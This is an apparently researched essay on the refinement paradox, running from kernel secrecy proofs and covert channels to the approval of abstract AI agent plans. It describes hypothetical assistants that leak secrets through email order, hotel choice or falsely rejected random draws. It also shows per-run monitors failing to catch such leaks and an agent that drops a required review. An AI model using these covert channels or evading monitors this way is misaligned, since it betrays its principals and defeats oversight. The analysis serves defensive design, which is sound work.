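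*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains how seL4's developers dealt with the refinement paradox. They used the simplest remedy from the previous section, making all observable behaviour deterministic in the specification. They could then prove secrecy for the specification and extend the result to the kernel's C code using the existing refinement proof.

The secrecy they proved is called nonleakage. Roughly, if two states of the computer match in everything a partition can read, they still match after the system has run, unless information has arrived by an approved route. The developers proved "unwinding conditions", which require each individual step to preserve this match. Nonleakage follows from these conditions, so the developers didn't have to compare whole runs.

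The proof applies only to a kernel configured as the proof requires, and it doesn't cover timing. Even with fixed turns, a partition can measure how quickly its own memory accesses finish, which depends partly on what the previous partition left in the processor's cache (a small, fast, shared memory). Ruling out such leaks requires a further proof about the hardware, which is the subject of *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*.

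seL4's developers proved things about a kernel that already existed. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, started instead from ARINC 653, a safety standard for separation kernels that is used in aircraft. It describes 57 services in more than 100 pages of ordinary prose. They turned the main parts into two formal specifications, one more detailed than the other, and proved that both keep partitions' information apart. For the second, they had to prove only that the new variables and operations were safe, because the rest followed from the first.

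In the process, they found six covert channels in the standard and in three kernels based on it. A kernel could therefore follow the standard exactly and still leak. The proofs cover only the specifications. Zhao and colleagues compared the kernels' code with the specifications by reading it, which is less reliable than the proof that connects seL4's specification to its code. They also considered only single-core computers, where nothing else can run while the kernel is in the middle of an operation.

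*A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) describes SAFE, an experimental computer design that controls the flow of information within programs as well as between them. The hardware attaches a label to every piece of data. If a program adds a public 7 to a secret 5, the machine labels the resulting 12 as secret. It also labels its position in the program, so when a branch depends on a secret, whatever follows from that branch is labeled secret too.

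Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved noninterference for an abstract machine with these labels built in, then used refinement to carry it down to a model of the hardware and the software that manages the labels. They had planned to verify all the critical system software, but this "proved to be too ambitious", so they used a simplified model with a handful of instructions. The model runs a single program with no open choices, which is why refinement preserves its secrecy. It has no scheduler and no communication between programs. It also halts when a program tries to break the rules, and the definition of noninterference ignores whatever an observer could learn from the halt.

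### One specification and two ways to send a message

Sequential proofs like these are harder to extend to computers with several cores, where one program can observe another in the middle of an operation. Sun and colleagues, whose method handles this case, illustrate the problem with three threads that exchange messages. Thread 1 may send to thread 2, thread 2 to thread 3, and thread 3 to thread 1, but thread 2 may not send directly to thread 1.

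Each thread has a queue for incoming messages. As specified, "send" checks that the message is allowed and adds it to the receiver's queue if there is room. If the queue is full, it discards the message. Sun and colleagues compare a secure implementation, which does only what the specification describes, with an insecure one that also notifies the sender when the queue is full.

Most programmers would consider the error report an improvement, but thread 2 can use it to send forbidden information to thread 1. Suppose thread 1 has filled thread 2's queue. To send a 1, thread 2 leaves the queue full. To send a 0, it reads one message, which frees a space. Thread 1 then tries to send another message and gets an error only if the bit was 1. The queue is full afterward in either case, so the threads can repeat this for the next bit.

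Both versions refine the specification, because the usual test compares only the messages in the queues, and these are always the same. The specification hides the state of the receiver's queue from the sender, but it doesn't mention error reports, so the test allows them. As with the compilers, the leak comes from something that can be observed but isn't in the model. The secure version also has a drawback, since a sender is never told that a message was lost.

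The insecure version has a second leak, which is harder to spot. It counts the attempts to send to each thread, and it raises the count before checking whether the message is allowed. If the message is forbidden, it lowers the count again, so the system looks the same before and after the operation. But when thread 2 tries to send thread 1 a forbidden message, thread 1 may be running on another core, where it can read the count before it is lowered. Methods designed for one program at a time miss this leak because they treat the operation as a single step.

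In Sun and colleagues' remedy, the engineer first states everything each thread can observe, including details such as error reports and counters, and then examines every small step of the implementation. Each step must either change nothing that any thread can observe or correspond to a step in the specification. In the second case, the security policy must either allow both steps or forbid both. Raising the counter fails this test because thread 1 can see the change and no step in the specification reveals as much.

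Sun and colleagues applied the method to message passing in the multicore version of ARINC 653. Two covert channels known from the single-core version were still there, and the team proved that a corrected design was secure. They also verified a sealed-bid auction, which has to release some information at the end. In both cases, the proofs took little more work than an ordinary refinement proof.

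The method doesn't cover timing. It also assumes that neither secrets nor anything the threads can observe affects which thread runs next. Mestel calls such scheduling choices "innocent". The proof wouldn't apply to a real scheduler that gave extra time to threads with long queues.

### Fixed plans and labels for AI agents

These techniques suggest ways to protect secrets when the program is an AI agent, though with some complications. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. One defence is to fix the sequence of tool calls (requests to other software, such as "send this email") before the agent reads anything untrusted. A malicious email then can't add a call or change the order, just as a busy partition in seL4 can't change which partition runs next.

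This wouldn't stop the leak in the supplier example. The assistant knows the reserve price before it reads any supplier's email, so the sequence it fixes may already encode the price.

A fixed sequence can also contain conditions. Suppose the plan is to ask for a lower quote whenever the first one is above the reserve price. Each supplier can then tell whether its quote was above that price by whether it gets a second email. If it is allowed to quote again, it can narrow the price down the same way the malicious developer searched for root's password. A constant-time version of the plan would ask every supplier for a second quote, whatever the first one was, which would mean sending some unnecessary emails.

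Labels like SAFE's would catch this condition, because a value labelled secret determines whether an email goes out. They are less useful for the order of the suppliers. Once a language model has read the price, anything the model writes might depend on the price, so a system that guarantees secrecy would have to label all of the model's later output secret, including a harmless alphabetical list. It would probably be more practical to keep the price away from the model that writes the plan and have a few lines of ordinary code compare the price with the quotes.

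## How planning theory treats the details of an abstract plan

The protections described so far come from computer security, where researchers prepare for the worst way of filling in the details. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, usually look for the best way. They can do this because the system that makes the plan normally also decides how to carry it out.

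Suppose the company in the supplier example sends a buyer to inspect supplier D's factory. The assistant proposes to "book a flight, then a hotel", and the manager approves. If there are 12 flights and 30 hotels to choose from, this abstract plan has 360 completions, not counting the choice of seats and room types.

A high-level action is one that a planner can carry out through different sequences of smaller steps. Lascarides (2020), in *Planning and Acting in the Real World II*, gives the example of getting from home to San Francisco airport. One option is to drive to the long-term car park and take a shuttle, which requires a car at home. Another is to take a taxi, which requires cash. A planner that uses hierarchical task networks starts with a few high-level actions and replaces each with one of its options. An option may contain further high-level actions, so the planner keeps replacing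 them until only steps that the system can execute directly are left.

Planning researchers call each replacement a refinement, in much the same sense as computer security researchers use the word. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) treats an abstract plan as the set of all detailed plans that fit it. A refinement is a less abstract plan whose set is a subset of the original plan's set. Clarkson and Schneider apply the same subset test to systems.

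Long plans would be unmanageable without high-level actions. Earning a PhD could take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key, according to *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes AI agents that also start at a high level. They turn an instruction into a list of subgoals, then choose clicks and searches one at a time, based on what they observe. Someone who approves the subgoals can't inspect the clicks, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

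### Abstract plans that nobody can complete

An abstract plan may have no workable completion. Suppose the assistant proposes a flight and a hotel without considering the travel budget. If even the cheapest flight leaves too little money for a room, the assistant has to go back and propose something else, such as a train and a hotel.

Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* studies when a planner can avoid going back to change an abstract plan. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can complete every abstract solution without revising it. In one example, a robot has to move to the next room and leave the door closed behind it. The abstract plan ignores whether the door is open, so its only step is to go through. The planner completes it by adding steps to open the door first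 and close it afterwards. If the door could be locked and the robot had no key, the same abstract plan might be impossible to complete.

The property matters because it can save an enormous amount of searching. Suppose a detailed plan has eight steps, with ten options for each. A direct search might have to examine 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences. A hierarchical planner could expand one abstract step into two, then four, then eight. This involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 small problems, each with two steps to fill in and therefore 10² = 100 possibilities, for a total of 700. In general, if there are b options per step and each of n rounds makes the plan k times longer, the work falls from about b^(kⁿ) to about

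bᵏ · (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

These figures depend on the assumptions that the small problems don't interfere with each other and that the planner never has to go back. Bacchus and Yang consider the second assumption unrealistic, since the downward refinement property is "not often met in practice". They therefore calculate the average work when an abstract plan can be refined to the next level only with probability p.

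The search is hardest when p is in the middle. If p is close to 1, the planner rarely meets a dead end. If p is below 1/B, where B is the number of ways to fill in a plan at the next level, the planner meets many dead ends but discovers them quickly. In between, it may add a lot of detail before finding out that a plan won't work, and the wasted effort grows exponentially with the number of levels. The low range is little help in practice because B is usually large. With 360 ways to fill in a plan, p would have to be below about 0.3%. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments, abstraction made searches faster only when most abstract plans could be completed, and it sometimes made other searches slower.

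Robots often run into this problem. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto) describes a robot that has to empty a dishwasher. A plan that records only the position of each dish may tell the robot to pick up a plate that its arm can't reach because a spatula is in the way.

### Choices settled in the planner's favour

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe avoided the problem by redefining an abstract solution. In their "angelic semantics", an abstract plan is a solution if at least one of its completions reaches the goal, so the downward refinement property holds automatically. Ribeiro (2014), in *Angelic Processes*, describes an angelic choice as one that avoids failure whenever possible, an idea that first appeared in the theory of automata and Turing machines.

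To apply this test, a planner has to know which states it could reach. Lascarides writes Reach(s, h) for the set of states that at least one way of carrying out the high-level action h can produce, starting from state s. For two actions in a row, the planner takes every state that h₁ can produce and collects everything that h₂ can produce from there:

Reach(s, [h₁, h₂]) = ⋃ Reach(s′, h₂), over all s′ in Reach(s, h₁)

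A plan achieves the goal if its reachable set contains at least one goal state. It doesn't matter if other completions fail, because the planner can choose one that succeeds.

Calculating the exact set of reachable states may take as long as working out every completion, so planners use two approximations. The upper approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some others. In the airport example, taking a taxi uses up the cash and leaves the car at home, while driving keeps the cash and leaves the car at the airport. An upper approximation such as "the cash may be gone and the car may be at the airport" also covers the case where both are true, which neither option can produce. The lower approximation contains only states that are definitely reachable, but may omit some of them.

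If the lower approximation contains a goal state, the plan can be completed successfully, so the planner can commit to it before working out the details. If even the upper approximation contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan. Otherwise, the planner has to fill in more detail to find out whether the plan can succeed.

Suppose the buyer must be at supplier D's factory by 9:00 on Monday, and only three completions are available. The company forbids staff to accept gifts from bidders, but nobody has told the assistant.

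| Completion | At the factory by 9:00? | Cost | Acceptable to the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday flight, station hotel | Yes | €380 | Yes |
| Sunday flight, free room in supplier D's guest house | Yes | €220 | No |
| Monday flight, station hotel | No | €310 | No |

The assistant knows that the Sunday flight arrives in time, so the lower approximation of "Book a flight, then a hotel" contains a goal state, and the plan is a guaranteed solution. But if the assistant is also trying to save money, it will book the guest house.

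The unacceptable completion can also affect which abstract plan the manager sees. Vega-Brown and Roy judge an abstract plan by its cheapest detailed plan between a given start and end, and use upper and lower bounds on this cost to discard plans that can't be the best. By this measure, flying costs €220. If the alternative is a train and an ordinary hotel for €300, the assistant will discard the train plan and propose flying. Without the guest house, flying would cost €380 and the assistant would propose the train.

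Vega-Brown and Roy require the planner to keep track of every detailed plan until there is a reason to discard it. This lets them guarantee a near-optimal plan, and they found such plans for problems with 10¹³ states. The guarantee is useful to the manager if the goal and the criteria for ranking plans include everything the manager cares about. Here they don't, so a more thorough search only makes the assistant more likely to find the guest house.

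### Testing every completion

The manager doesn't control the assistant's choices, so a stricter test may be more appropriate. In planning, a choice is demonic if the environment makes it and the planner has to be ready for every outcome. (Mestel used the word more narrowly, for choices that someone who knows a secret can use to send information.)

Srivastava and colleagues show that leaving details out of a description can produce either kind of choice. In their example, a robot can pick up a block from the left or the right. If the description leaves out the direction, the robot can still use whichever side suits its next step, so the choice is angelic. If the description leaves out whether the robot is holding the block, "place the block" may or may not move it, and the planner has to allow for both results because it can't choose between them.

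Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* defines a set of instructions as a solution if at least one way of executing it reaches the goal, and as a safe solution if every way does. For example, a robot that unloads a ship and then parks may end up in any of several places, and instructions that cover only one of them are a solution but not a safe one. According to the newsletter Computer Things, people who work in formal methods prefer the "demonic" reading, which requires every way to succeed, because they are "paranoid to a fault".

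A manager applying the demonic test to the trip would require all three completions to be acceptable. The plan fails the test because of the guest house and the Monday flight. The assistant could repair it by proposing "book a Sunday flight, then a hotel that no bidder owns".

The demonic test would be far too cautious for most of a planner's own decisions. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if a description leaves out the speed and path of a robot's arm, a planner that treats every possibility as a real danger has to prepare for broken dishes all over the kitchen whenever the arm moves. But the robot can choose not to swing its arm into the dishes. Whether someone else can rely on that choice depends on what the robot is trying to do.

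### Why neither test protects a secret

Let C be the set of completions that a plan allows, G the set that reach the goal, and A the set that the manager would accept. The two tests are

angelic: C ∩ G ≠ ∅

demonic: C ⊆ A

The angelic test requires at least one completion in C to reach the goal, and the demonic test requires every completion in C to be acceptable. For both tests, we can judge each completion on its own, but noninterference depends on comparing what the assistant does with what it would have done if the secret had been different.

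Suppose the repaired plan leaves only two completions, with the same Sunday flight and a room at either the North Hotel or the South Hotel. The rooms cost the same, the manager is happy with both, and either gets the buyer to the factory on time, so the plan passes both tests. Supplier D is sending a driver to collect the buyer from the hotel. If the assistant books the North Hotel when the reserve price is below €2 million and the South Hotel otherwise, the pick-up address reveals one bit about the price. An assistant that always books the North Hotel reveals nothing about it. Neither test can distinguish these two assistants, because every booking either makes is acceptable and reaches the goal.

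If a plan passes the demonic test, so does every narrower version of it, because the test checks a trace property. A narrower version of a plan that passes the angelic test can fail it, because an implementer might remove the only completion that reaches the goal. This rarely worries planning researchers, since a planner searching for a way to reach the goal will keep that completion.

One could try to add secrecy to the goal by requiring the trip to end in a state where supplier D still considers every reserve price possible. Morgan's shadow is a similar record of what an observer could still believe. But one can't calculate this record from a single completion, because it also depends on which hotels the assistant would have booked if the reserve price had been different.

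### When an abstract description can be trusted

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives exact conditions under which someone can reason about an agent using only an abstract description. A mapping connects this description to a detailed one, both written in logic, by assigning a small program to each abstract action and a detailed condition to each abstract fact.

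In one example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The abstract actions are taking a route and delivering. To take a route, the agent drives along two roads in succession, and it may use any open road for each part. To deliver, it unloads the shipment and gets a signature. A shipment has priority if it is express or the weather is bad.

The abstract description is sound if it meets two requirements. First, whenever it implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some result, the detailed description must imply that at least one way of completing the sequence is possible and achieves the same result. Second, whenever the detailed description allows that some way of carrying out an abstract action might occur, the abstract description must allow that the action might occur. A complete abstraction meets the same requirements with the two descriptions swapped,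 so the abstract description includes every plan that is certain to work and allows only actions that can happen.

If a manager approves "take route A, take route C, deliver" on the basis of a sound abstraction, at least one choice of roads will get the shipment to the café. As in angelic semantics, a good completion is guaranteed to exist, but not every completion has to be good. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the approach to unpredictable environments. If an abstract strategy reaches the goal whatever the environment does, some detailed strategy does too, so the environment's choices are treated as demonic while the agent's are still angelic.

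Banihashemi and colleagues also give conditions under which each detailed run corresponds to only one abstract run. A system could then watch the agent and explain its actions in abstract terms, for instance to a client or manager. This report would show whether the agent had taken route B instead of route C, but not whether its choice of roads contained a message, because every completion of an abstract plan produces the same report. In the supplier example, the agent could contact the suppliers in any of 40,320 sequences and the report would still be "asked the eight suppliers for quotes, one at a time".

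Researchers have begun to generate abstract descriptions automatically. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) derives them directly from detailed descriptions in certain restricted cases, while *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) has language models write them. A language model may get the abstraction wrong, so *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) adds an automatic check. The check tries to turn an abstract plan into a detailed one and reports an error if no detailed action matches an abstract one or if the detailed plan misses the goal. This finds plans that don't work, but an abstraction could pass the check and still allow completions that a manager would refuse.

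### Agents that choose their own details

Angelic semantics assumes that whoever makes the plan can also choose how to complete it. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) study a system where the planner doesn't have that choice. A conventional planning program chooses a sequence of tasks, such as booking a flight and then a hotel, and hands each task to an agent based on a language model. The agent searches the available bookings and picks one.

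Daneshi and colleagues compare this arrangement with hierarchical task networks, but note that the central planner "may not have complete control" over the refinement an agent chooses. One reason is that language models are unpredictable. Another is that listing every airline, departure time and layover would make the central planner's problem too large to solve. The agent also has to act before it can settle the details, since it doesn't know which flights are available until it searches.

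The central planner therefore has to handle both an agent's mistakes and its legitimate choices. Daneshi and colleagues call the legitimate choices angelic, and note that planners designed for unpredictable outcomes can't represent them directly. But an angelic choice helps the central planner only if the agent is trying to make the whole plan succeed and knows enough to do so. An agent that books the cheapest flight without knowing the hotel's check-in time may spoil the next step. Daneshi and colleagues suggest telling each agent about the overall plan, what has happened so far and what the other agents can do, though how much an agent needs to know is an open question.

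A demonstration system books trips using agents that run on Google's Gemma4-31B model. The booking agent has access to the travel budget, which the central planner's description leaves out. If the item in the plan is too expensive, the agent looks for an affordable one of the same type. After each booking, a monitoring program checks the result.

If the agent fails to book anything, the system usually tries again. If the agent makes the more serious error of booking something different from what the plan specified, the system keeps the booking and replans the rest of the trip. It does cancel a booking if the times conflict, for example if a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. The new plan may achieve the original goal, but a manager who approved a particular hotel could end up with a different one and a schedule rearranged around it.

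The demonstration can't handle a trip for which even the alternatives are too expensive, because the system would have to cancel earlier bookings to free up money. Daneshi and colleagues describe this case as a violation of the downward refinement property and leave it to future work. They report no success rates, and they acknowledge that the demonstration shows only that the approach is feasible and doesn't begin to address the main challenges.

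Daneshi and colleagues' suggestion to give agents more information would help the bookings fit together, but it could make secrets harder to protect, because an agent that knows the whole plan and its history may know the secrets too. The budget in the demonstration might be one such secret, although they don't discuss secrecy. Suppose the plan calls only for "a hotel", and the agent books the best one the remaining budget allows. Anyone who finds out where the traveller is staying could then estimate the budget. The monitoring program would find no error, because the booking matches the plan and the times fit.

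## What a person approves when approving an abstract AI plan

In Daneshi and colleagues' demonstration, agents fill in the details of a trip. Some proposals for overseeing much more capable AI would divide far larger projects in a similar way. AI systems would draw up plans, people would decide which to adopt, and other AI systems would work out the details.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for picturing advanced AI as an "open agency" rather than as a single agent that makes its own plans, perhaps secretly, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models such as language models propose many plans, and other systems criticise and compare them to help people choose. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules, while independent monitors check the results. Drexler has in mind projects like building a factory or developing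 a drug, but thinks the same pattern suits planning a trip, where the agent only makes the reservations.

People can read such a plan before anyone acts on it, which is an advantage over a plan hidden inside an agent. But a plan for a factory won't specify which of several suitable contractors gets the first phone call. The agent decides that, subject to its budget and schedule, which are both trace properties. Drexler also points out that the model divides roles, and that a very capable system could fill any of them. The agent that makes the calls might therefore know exactly what the company is willing to pay.

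### From open agency to Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple took the name and many of the ideas for his "open agency architecture" from Drexler. As Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, the plan is for AI systems to help people build a mathematical model of the world and agree on a list of requirements, most of them about harms to avoid. Developers would then train an AI system in this model and prove that it meets the requirements before letting it act.

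This system would make only high-level decisions. For each task, it would write a specification for a narrow agent, which might write a program, operate a robot or talk to a patient. The high-level system might run for a week at a time, while a narrow agent might run for a minute.

That leaves many decisions to the narrow agents. The high-level system receives little information beyond whether they reached their goals, and they train in simulations that are more detailed than the overall model. Two conversations that sound quite different to a patient might achieve the same goal and be indistinguishable to the high-level system. A proof about the high-level decisions therefore wouldn't be enough to rule out an agent revealing a secret through its wording.

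Dalrymple developed these ideas into a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper". People audit a mathematical model of the environment and a specification of what counts as safe. AI systems then produce a controller (for an electricity grid, say) and a proof that the probability of an unsafe run stays below a set limit in every starting situation the model covers. A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a wider family of approaches that also combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

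The gatekeeper leaves less undecided than a plan does, because the proof covers the finished controller. But the people who approved the specification have still decided only what it requires. If the specification defines safety for each run separately, an assistant that encodes the reserve price in the order of its emails will pass, because each run is safe by that definition.

Dalrymple's specifications can also compare two possible courses of events. One example limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A language that can express this could presumably also express a secrecy requirement, which compares an assistant's behaviour at two reserve prices, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

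ARIA has since changed direction. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), by Dalrymple, explains that AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new programme thesis, says that £18 million went from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its total budget as £59 million and lists Ammann as the new director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The programme's main application is now cybersecurity, where eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

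Approval matters just as much in the new version. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over proving things, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### Three things approval could mean

Suppose the manager approves the plan to ask eight suppliers for quotes in any order. As in the previous section, let C be the set of completions the plan allows, G the set that reach the goal, and A the set the manager would accept. Now add the planner's rule f, where f(s) is the completion the planner would choose if the secret were s. Write obs(c) for what the observer sees of a completion c. The approval could then mean any of the following:

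success is possible: C ∩ G ≠ ∅

every completion is acceptable: C ⊆ A

the choice reveals nothing: obs(f(s)) = obs(f(s′)) for all secrets s and s′

The first two conditions are the angelic and demonic tests from planning. The last one is about f, which the plan doesn't mention. (If the planner chooses partly at random, the condition is that every observation has the same probability whatever the secret is.)

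As with the two hotels, an acceptable set of completions doesn't guarantee an acceptable rule. Suppose the manager reads all 40,320 possible orders and approves each one, so that C ⊆ A. If the reserve price were €100 higher, the assistant with the arithmetic code would replace E, G, D, C, A, H, F, B with E, G, D, C, B, A, F, H. The manager has approved both orders but has never seen the rule that makes the assistant switch between them.

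*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gap in guards that screen an AI agent's actions one at a time. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free at both times in both runs, so both offers are honest, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy, which the assistant should keep private.

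Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any leak of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Any single run could have come from an assistant that always makes the same offer and so reveals nothing about the interview. Flagging that assistant would be a false alarm, so the monitor must let every run pass.

They also tested nine language models as guards, with 30 trials each. When the models judged each action separately, eight of them never blocked the leaking assistant. The ninth blocked it three times but also blocked a harmless assistant once. When the same models were shown both runs side by side, eight detected the leak every time, and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials. The guards had failed mostly because they had no second run to compare, and a manager who approves a single list of suppliers has none either.

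That work is about authorizing actions, so extending the refinement paradox to the approval of AI plans is still an inference. The inference is fairly short, because an abstract plan is a specification in the sense that it permits a set of runs and the planner picks among them.

Other schemes for delegating work to agents mainly ensure that every completion is acceptable. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes "delegation envelopes", sets of actions that an institution approves in advance. For example, an agent might be allowed to rebook a domestic trip by itself if the cabin class stays the same and the fare doesn't rise too much, but have to ask before changing an international one.

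Armesto and Kolb recognise that steps that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together, so they add rules about sequences of actions. For example, a company may allow someone to draft a payment or approve one, but not both for the same payment. These rules would catch the improper payment, because both steps appear in the same record, but they wouldn't catch the coded order, because the envelope contains all 40,320 orders.

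*PACE* (2026) makes a related point about the skills and tool descriptions that developers give to agents. A skill's security depends on all the behaviours it can lead to in different contexts, and no audit of the skill itself can list them all.

### When the paradox applies to a plan

The paradox endangers an approved plan when three conditions hold. The planner has access to the secret, or to something correlated with it, when it settles a choice the plan left open. The observer can see the result of that choice. The requirement isn't subset-closed, so the plan can satisfy it while some narrower version of the plan does not.

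The supplier plan meets all of these conditions if the manager uses the weaker reading of noninterference, on which any order must remain possible at any price. (In van der Meyden and Zhang's example, fixing the order revealed a secret that the scheduler didn't know, but only because the order worked like an encryption key. No such key protects the reserve price.)

Pandey and colleagues' stricter definition requires the assistant to make the same offers in any two runs that match in everything it may disclose. This is a form of observational determinism, which refinement preserves, but the plan "offer any free slot" violates it even before refinement. A manager who used this definition would have to reject the plan or ask how the assistant will choose a slot. The paradox therefore affects only approvers who rely on the weaker definition.

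Many worries about AI agents don't meet the conditions. If the manager is concerned only that the assistant might overspend, delete files or write to a supplier that isn't on the list, the manager need only approve a plan whose completions all avoid these things. Most of the harms Dalrymple wants to prevent are also events within a single run, so the paradox is no obstacle to ruling them out.

It also doesn't apply if the manager reviews the finished list before the assistant sends any emails, because no visible detail is then left open. But this review protects the secret less than one might expect, because the manager can't tell from a single list whether it contains a code. The review helps if the manager changes the details, for instance by sorting the list alphabetically, or asks what the list would have been at another price.

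Two other failures can look similar. In the first, the plan omits a harmful detail. Suppose the assistant proposes to "ask for quotes" and doesn't mention that it will attach the company's budget. The manager is misled about what the plan involves, and a clearer plan or a ban on attachments would have prevented the harm. In the second, the agent departs from its plan, for example by writing to only five of the eight suppliers. A single log is enough to reveal either problem. The assistant with the arithmetic code, by contrast, discloses that the order is open and then does exactly what the plan says.

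### What an approver could require

The manager could ask for a fixed public rule for each open choice, such as "alphabetical order, but leave suppliers that are closed today until last". Anyone who knows which suppliers are closed can work out the one permitted order and compare it with the log. Following the rule is a trace property, so refinement preserves it and an auditor can check it one run at a time.

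This doesn't contradict Pandey and colleagues' theorem, because the auditor now accepts false alarms. Any other order counts as a violation, even if it is harmless. The company loses some flexibility as a result. For example, the assistant can't start with the supplier that usually takes longest to reply, unless somebody thought to put that in the rule.

A fixed rule also doesn't restrict choices that nobody listed. If the assistant can send each email at any minute within its own hour, the eight sending times could carry 8 · log₂ 60 ≈ 47 bits, about three times as much as the order.

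Another option is to have the assistant draw up the list before the finance department tells it the secret reserve price. The assistant could then use any convenient order, and the manager would need only a saved copy of the list and a record of when the assistant gained access to the price.

This works less well when circumstances change. If supplier G turns out to be closed, the assistant has to revise the list when it already knows the price, and the revision could reveal information about that price. The same goes for anything else it decides later, such as how to word a reply. The manager should also check what else the assistant had read, since last year's contract might be enough to estimate this year's price.

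If flexibility matters less, somebody who doesn't know the price could draw the order by lot. Pandey and colleagues' strict requirement would forbid this harmless randomness, so they recommend requiring statistical independence instead for agents that behave partly at random. A fair draw meets that requirement, though it may produce an inconvenient order.

The draw also has to be final. Suppose the assistant can reject one draw by falsely claiming that the order is impractical, and it uses the order to signal the price to an accomplice, with A before B if the price is at least €2 million and B before A otherwise. The first draw gives the order it needs half the time, and when it doesn't, the second draw does half the time, so the assistant gets that order with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the two price ranges were equally likely beforehand, the accomplice can now guess the right one 75%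 of the time instead of 50%. Whoever runs the draw should therefore record every attempt.

Pandey and colleagues suggest preventing leaks by generating whatever the agent discloses from authorised information alone. The scheduling assistant would see only which times are free, and the purchasing assistant only the list of suppliers. This removes the leak without anyone working out the agent's rule or its motives. It requires an extra run of the model, and the agent can no longer use the secret for legitimate purposes. That restriction matters very little in the supplier example, because nobody needs the reserve price until the quotes arrive.

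*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that people should consider access when they choose between plans, not only when they grant permissions for a chosen plan. In one of its examples, an agent could write a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. The second plan might need all of its permissions, even though the first does the job and discloses less. A manager could compare purchasing plans in the same way and prefer one in which the agent that writes the emails never sees the price.

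Separating the planner from the executor, as Drexler proposes, isn't enough by itself to protect a secret. If a planner that has access to the price writes "ask E, then G, then D" and an executor without that access follows that order, the order reveals as much as it would without the separation. The system that makes the visible choices must have neither the secret nor other documents from which it could work the secret out.

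Finally, the manager could require renewed approval at each level of detail. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an automated version for agents that keep setting themselves new subgoals. A person first approves a formal contract that specifies permitted sequences of actions, forbidden states and resource limits. Before the agent can adopt a new subgoal, a separate program checks that everything the agent might then do is still within the contract. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, the agent must stop until the program rechecks its plan.

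In one example, an agent tries to repair a failed software release. It may select a new version and direct customers to it, but must not direct them to a version nobody has reviewed. The agent replaces its goal with the easier one of getting the site to respond, and skips the review. A guard that checked each action separately would allow this, since selecting a version and directing customers to it are each permitted. Zhu and Wang's program rejects the new goal before any customer reaches the unreviewed version. In their test of 96 cases, the agent never reached a forbidden state in the 48 where its plan had drifted, and it completed its task in the other 48.

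The method requires someone to write the contract in formal terms, and it can delay the agent whenever the program lacks the evidence to reach a decision. The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the checks.

The check has a more basic problem with secrecy. It requires the sequences under a new subgoal to be a subset of those already permitted, which is ordinary refinement, the same test that caused the secrecy problem. Repeating it at every level doesn't help, because an assistant that proposes the subgoal "ask E, then G, then D", and so on, would pass each time.

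A different test could, such as the one in Sun and colleagues' method, which requires each refinement to preserve certain conditions on what every step reveals. Sun and colleagues note that one can derive other security properties from such conditions, including TA-security, which prevents leaks through the order of actions. But somebody would then have to state in advance everything each supplier can observe.

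The manager could also test the planner by giving it several invented reserve prices and comparing the lists it produces. This comes closest to examining the rule f directly. With the arithmetic code, any two prices that differ by at least €100 would expose the leak. But an assistant that used a code only above €3 million would pass every test with lower prices. And if the assistant's choices are partly random, Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of trials can settle the question with certainty.

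### Would an honest planner leak the secret?

One could object that this matters only if the assistant wants to betray the company, and some evidence supports that objection. Pandey and colleagues gave the scheduling task to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the private reason for the busy slot while keeping the free slots the same. They found no leaks in 80 trials. The leak rate is therefore below 3.7% with 95% confidence, though only for one model and one task.

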